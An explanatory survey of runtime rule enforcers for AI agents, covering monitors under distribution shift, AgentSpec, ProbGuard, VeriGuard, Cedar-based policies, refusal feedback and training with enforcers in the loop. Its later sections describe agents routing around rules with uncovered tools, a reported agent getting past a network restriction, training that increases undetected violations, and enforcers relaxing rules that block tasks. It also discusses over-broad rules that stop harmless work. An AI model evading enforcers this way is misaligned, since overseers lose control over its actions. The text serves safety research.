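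*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests how well monitors work when conditions change, using recorded runs of real robots controlled by four models that turn images and instructions into movements. After the robots switched to a new task, a monitor that had stopped learning scored only 0.49 to 0.58 at ranking failed runs above successful ones, where 0.5 is chance. A monitor that kept learning from the outcome of each run did no better in the first ten runs after the switch, scoring 0.53, but in runs 21 to 30 it scored 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the monitor that had stopped learning. On the original task, the monitors trained in advance did better than the one that kept learning.

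In these runs the task changed while the robot's policy stayed the same, but a policy that is still learning could also make a frozen monitor outdated. A monitor that keeps learning can adapt only after it has observed the outcomes of some runs, including some failures.

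## Runtime rules for language-model agents that keep learning

A language model only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser, a payment service or a Python interpreter. When the model writes a tool call, a program runs the call, adds the result to the model's context (the text it has read so far) and runs the model again. An enforcer can check each call before the program runs it.

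Language-model agents act through commands and messages, and nobody can list everything that might happen after an agent sends an email or runs a program it has just written. Without such a list, an algorithm can't compute a safe set the way shields do. Most rules for these agents are therefore based on the proposed tool call alone, or on that call and the record of earlier ones.

Suppose a user gives an agent $1,000 for a trip. The agent finds a non-refundable flight for $700, and no hotel costs less than $400.

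- A rule that judges single calls, "no booking above $1,000", permits both bookings, and the agent spends $1,100.
- A rule that adds up past bookings permits the flight and blocks the hotel. The agent keeps to the budget, but the user has paid $700 for a flight without a place to stay.
- A rule with look-ahead blocks the flight, but it has to know the hotel prices in advance.

The second rule can always protect the budget because an agent that books nothing spends no money. Doing nothing is often safe with digital tools, so these agents need look-ahead less often than cars do. They still need it when an earlier action has started a process that continues by itself.

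### Triggers, checks and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and a response if all the conditions hold. In one of their examples, the trigger is a call to a money-transfer tool, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. There are four possible responses:

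- stop the task;
- ask the user to inspect the action;
- carry out a predefined action;
- tell the model which rule it is about to break, and let it propose something else.

The conditions in AgentSpec are ordinary Python functions, and AgentSpec does not prove that they do what their names suggest. For example, a function that searches a program's text for a delete command will miss a program that deletes files another way.

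Wang and colleagues first tested handwritten rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 (79%). Instructions in two categories asked for programming errors that the agent never made. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%, in line with the paper's headline figure of over 90%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run.

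On a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories and reduced the share of harmless tasks completed only from 59% to 54%. Evaluating a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds. However, the researchers had developed the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk, and one rule, which allowed pouring only onto a list of suitable objects, covered 96 of the hazardous cases. The tests show that people can write useful rules in this language, but they don't show how well the rules work against hazards nobody has described.

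### Predicting violations from past runs

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give an example that does need look-ahead. A household robot turns on the stove to boil water and then leaves to fetch a parcel. Neither action breaks a rule at first, but the robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Their system, originally called Pro2Guard, estimates the probability of such a violation in advance:

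1. The designer describes the state by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen.
2. A program records 30 runs of the task and counts how often each combination of answers follows another. In the stove example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 transitions from the starting state, or 17%.
3. From these frequencies, the program computes the probability that the robot will never reach a forbidden combination.
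4. If this probability falls below a threshold, the system stops the robot or adds a warning to the model's context.

The results for a robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini show what each response costs:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting made the robot safe mainly by preventing it from doing much. Warnings preserved most of its usefulness, but one run in seven was still unsafe because the model could ignore them.

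Wang and Wei also tested the method on driving software that doesn't use a language model. At one threshold, it warned of a violation up to 38.7 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe run. At the threshold without false alarms, the longest warning was 15.8 seconds.

ProbGuard has a particular weakness with learning agents because its frequencies describe how one agent behaves in its surroundings. If further training makes the robot leave the kitchen more often with the stove on, the old frequencies will underestimate the danger. A shield avoids this problem because its environment model lists what can follow each action, which remains valid when the policy changes. Wang and Wei collect all runs before deployment and leave updates during operation to future work. Even for an agent that doesn't change, 30 runs are too few for the statistical guarantee they prove. By their analysis,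 the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs.

### Policies with proofs

In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) use a language model to translate a safety request in English into a Python function that allows or denies actions. The model also writes formal conditions that the function must meet. It lists ambiguities in the request for the user to resolve, or picks the most plausible reading itself. After automatic tests, a verifier tries to prove that the function meets its conditions, and any error goes back to the model for another attempt.

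The proof does not cover two steps that depend on a language model. If the model misreads the request, the same mistake may appear in both the function and its conditions, and the proof will still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that users must check the conditions themselves. While the agent is running, a language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text. If it extracts the wrong recipient for an email, the function will work correctly but check the wrong recipient.

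On a benchmark of attacks against agents, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 52% to zero. The agent completed 63% of its tasks, compared with 42% without a defence. A simpler guard, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40% of its tasks. When the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof. The proof may prevent errors that the benchmark doesn't test for, but these results don't show that it does.

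Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. Its rules permit or forbid requests according to who is acting, what they want to do, which resource they want to use, and the surrounding circumstances. The policy engine allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, so it denies any request the rules don't mention. Cedar's developers support the language with a verification effort in the theorem prover Lean, according to *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026). Cedar also has a tool that translates policies into logical formulas, so an engineer can check whether one policy permits every possible request that another permits, and get a counterexample if it doesn't.

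Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) point out in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that Cedar keeps no record between requests. In the trip example, Cedar can enforce the total budget only if another program, which Cedar's proofs don't cover, adds up the bookings and supplies the total with each request.

The newer *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) supports rules about earlier calls. Its developers proved that the checker for these rules follows the definitions of the underlying logic. In tests with five small and medium-sized Qwen models on a benchmark of tool-using agents, the unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, while the guarded agents made none. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) also uses rules about past calls, but enforces them while the model is still writing the next call.

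Some systems also look ahead when they have a model. *MENTOR* (2026) follows an agent's calls through a game, as a shield does, and identifies which calls are unsafe and which make progress. A language model translates the task description and tool outputs into the game's terms, so a wrong translation can lead to a wrong verdict. *SiLR* (2026) simulates each proposed call before the agent can make it, but looks only one step ahead.

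### How well language models write the rules

Wang and colleagues asked o1, then OpenAI's leading model, to write AgentSpec rules. For the code agent, they gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples, and its rules flagged 87% of the remaining risky programs. For a self-driving car, they gave it no examples, and its rules prevented five of eight traffic violations. The household robot results are hard to interpret because the paper uses a single figure, 95.56%, for both precision and the share of risky cases stopped, which are different quantities.

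The model made some rules too narrow and others too broad. One rule protected only the configuration files named in the examples, not similar ones. Another, meant to prevent dangerous pouring, banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) measured translation into Cedar more precisely in *AutoCedar*. They gave 200 access requirements in English to GPT-6-Luna and compared its policies with known correct ones over every possible request. The model wrote an equivalent policy in 132 cases (66%), and in 178 cases (89%) with AutoCedar, a system that adds review and formal checks.

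AutoCedar has the model break the requirements into small statements, and a reviewer approves each one. A program then uses the approved statements to compute a floor, the set of requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling, the set of all requests it may allow. The model then writes the policy. If the policy falls outside these limits, Cedar's tools return a counterexample and the model tries again.

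Suppose a musician wants her band to be able to download her new album. A model could translate this as permission for any user whose role is "band member", which would include members of every other band. The review is needed to catch this mistake because every later check would test the policy against the same misreading.

All 197 policies that AutoCedar completed passed its checks, but 19 were wrong because their floor or ceiling was wrong. In 17 of these, the floor required access that the correct policy denies. The English requirements in this test were more explicit than real documents tend to be, so accuracy in practice may be lower.

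The reviewer can be a person or a second language model, but Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated human review. The rise from 66% to 89% therefore does not measure how many errors people would catch, and neither do the tests of AgentSpec and VeriGuard. Short statements next to the original English should be easier to judge than the temporal formulas that many people misread in earlier experiments, but this needs testing.

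Measuring how much a generated policy blocks can be misleading. Mondl and colleagues at the company Sondera translated an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar. Programmers in an earlier study had written guards for only 23 of those rules. In replays of recorded runs, the Cedar policy blocked nearly every run that tried to change a patient's record, including all 89 in one set of ordinary tasks. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence of better coverage, but a single rule against changing any record would have blocked those runs too. They didn't measure whether an agent could still do useful work under the policy.

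### How a refusal affects the current run

A block can affect what an agent learns in two ways, most immediately through the agent's context. When an enforcer blocks a call, the program has to return something in place of a result, even if only an empty response. The model reads this response and chooses its next call accordingly, although its weights stay the same. Unlike a robot behind a replacing shield, which may never find out that the shield changed its action, a language model can read which rule it broke and why.

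Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses to a violation, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the tool call and return nothing | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain the violation and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

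Only blocking calls made the agent reliably safe, though explanations made it much more useful. Sankar and colleagues also found that feedback reduced repeated attempts at blocked calls and, compared with a bare refusal, raised task success for four of their five models. *ToolSafe* (2026) trains a separate guard model to give such feedback before each call runs.

Feedback works only if the model can follow it, and *MENTOR* reports that small models may struggle to do so. It therefore offers a form of masking as an alternative, which changes the probabilities of the next word fragments so that the model can't write a forbidden call. But a model writes a tool's name before its arguments, so the mask can rule out the name only if every possible call to that tool is unsafe. In the trip example, the mask would have to let the model begin a booking and then restrict the choice of hotel.

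A refusal message also tells the agent what the enforcer checks. If the agent learns that its bookings may not exceed $1,000 in total, it may ask the user for more money or pay for the hotel with another tool that the rule doesn't cover. The message has no effect on later tasks unless a program saves it, so in a new conversation the agent may propose the same call again.

### How blocks affect later training

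The slower route is through the reward. If a developer trains the model on recorded runs and rewards completed tasks, a block that prevents completion lowers the reward, and training makes the calls that led to the block less likely. When a run succeeds after a refusal, training also reinforces whatever the agent did next, whether it found a permitted solution or a way around the rule. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in one of its training runs got past a network restriction.

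Few published experiments train a language-model agent with an enforcer in the loop. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) comes close by using an enforcer's verdicts as a training signal. The agent attempts each task several times. A program then replays each run and counts the calls that the enforcer would have denied. The reward is

r = u − λv,

where u is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, v is the number of denied calls, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The method doesn't maximise this reward directly. In one version, it fine-tunes the model only on successful runs without any denied calls. The reward also defines a preference between two runs of the same task, in which a run without denied calls beats a run with some.

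Retraining an agent only on successful runs with no detected violations should teach it to propose fewer forbidden calls, but it can also make undetected violations more frequent. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 20 succeed without breaking the policy, 40 succeed through violations that the enforcer detects, 5 succeed through violations that it misses, and the rest fail. The filter keeps 25 runs, so undetected violations rise from 5% of all runs to 20% of the training examples. If the retrained agent behaves like its examples, it will break the policy undetected four times as often as before.

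The enforcer checks the calls only when the program replays a run. It blocks none of them while the agent works, so the agent gets no examples of how to respond well to a refusal. The method also provides little training on the tasks where the agent needs it most. If only 1% of the attempts at a task succeed without a violation, ten attempts will produce a usable example less than 10% of the time.

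*SiLR* gives graded verdicts instead of a plain yes or no, and suggests also using them for training. An agent could learn from these verdicts that one forbidden call was less harmful than another, even if none of its attempts were fully acceptable.

### Enforcers that change with the agent

Developers are also starting to let the enforcer learn. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) updates an agent's guard and the safety rules around it from experience during deployment. It also cites SafeEvolve, which optimises the agent's policy and the safety rules together. Learning may help an enforcer keep up with new risks, but the convergence results for filtered agents assume a fixed enforcer. If the same measure of success drives updates to both the policy and the rules, the system may relax a rule just because it prevents the agent from completing tasks.

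*VEPA* (2026) tries to limit this danger by letting language models propose changes to a formal policy but not verify the changes or control enforcement.

A series of small changes can still add up, like the bookings in the trip example. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, proposes recording each update so that developers can see whether individually reasonable choices accumulate into drift. If each update may raise a spending limit by at most 5%, twelve updates can raise it by about 80%. Comparing each version only with the previous one would miss this, but a developer who uses Cedar could check each version against the original policy and get an example of a request that only the new version permits.
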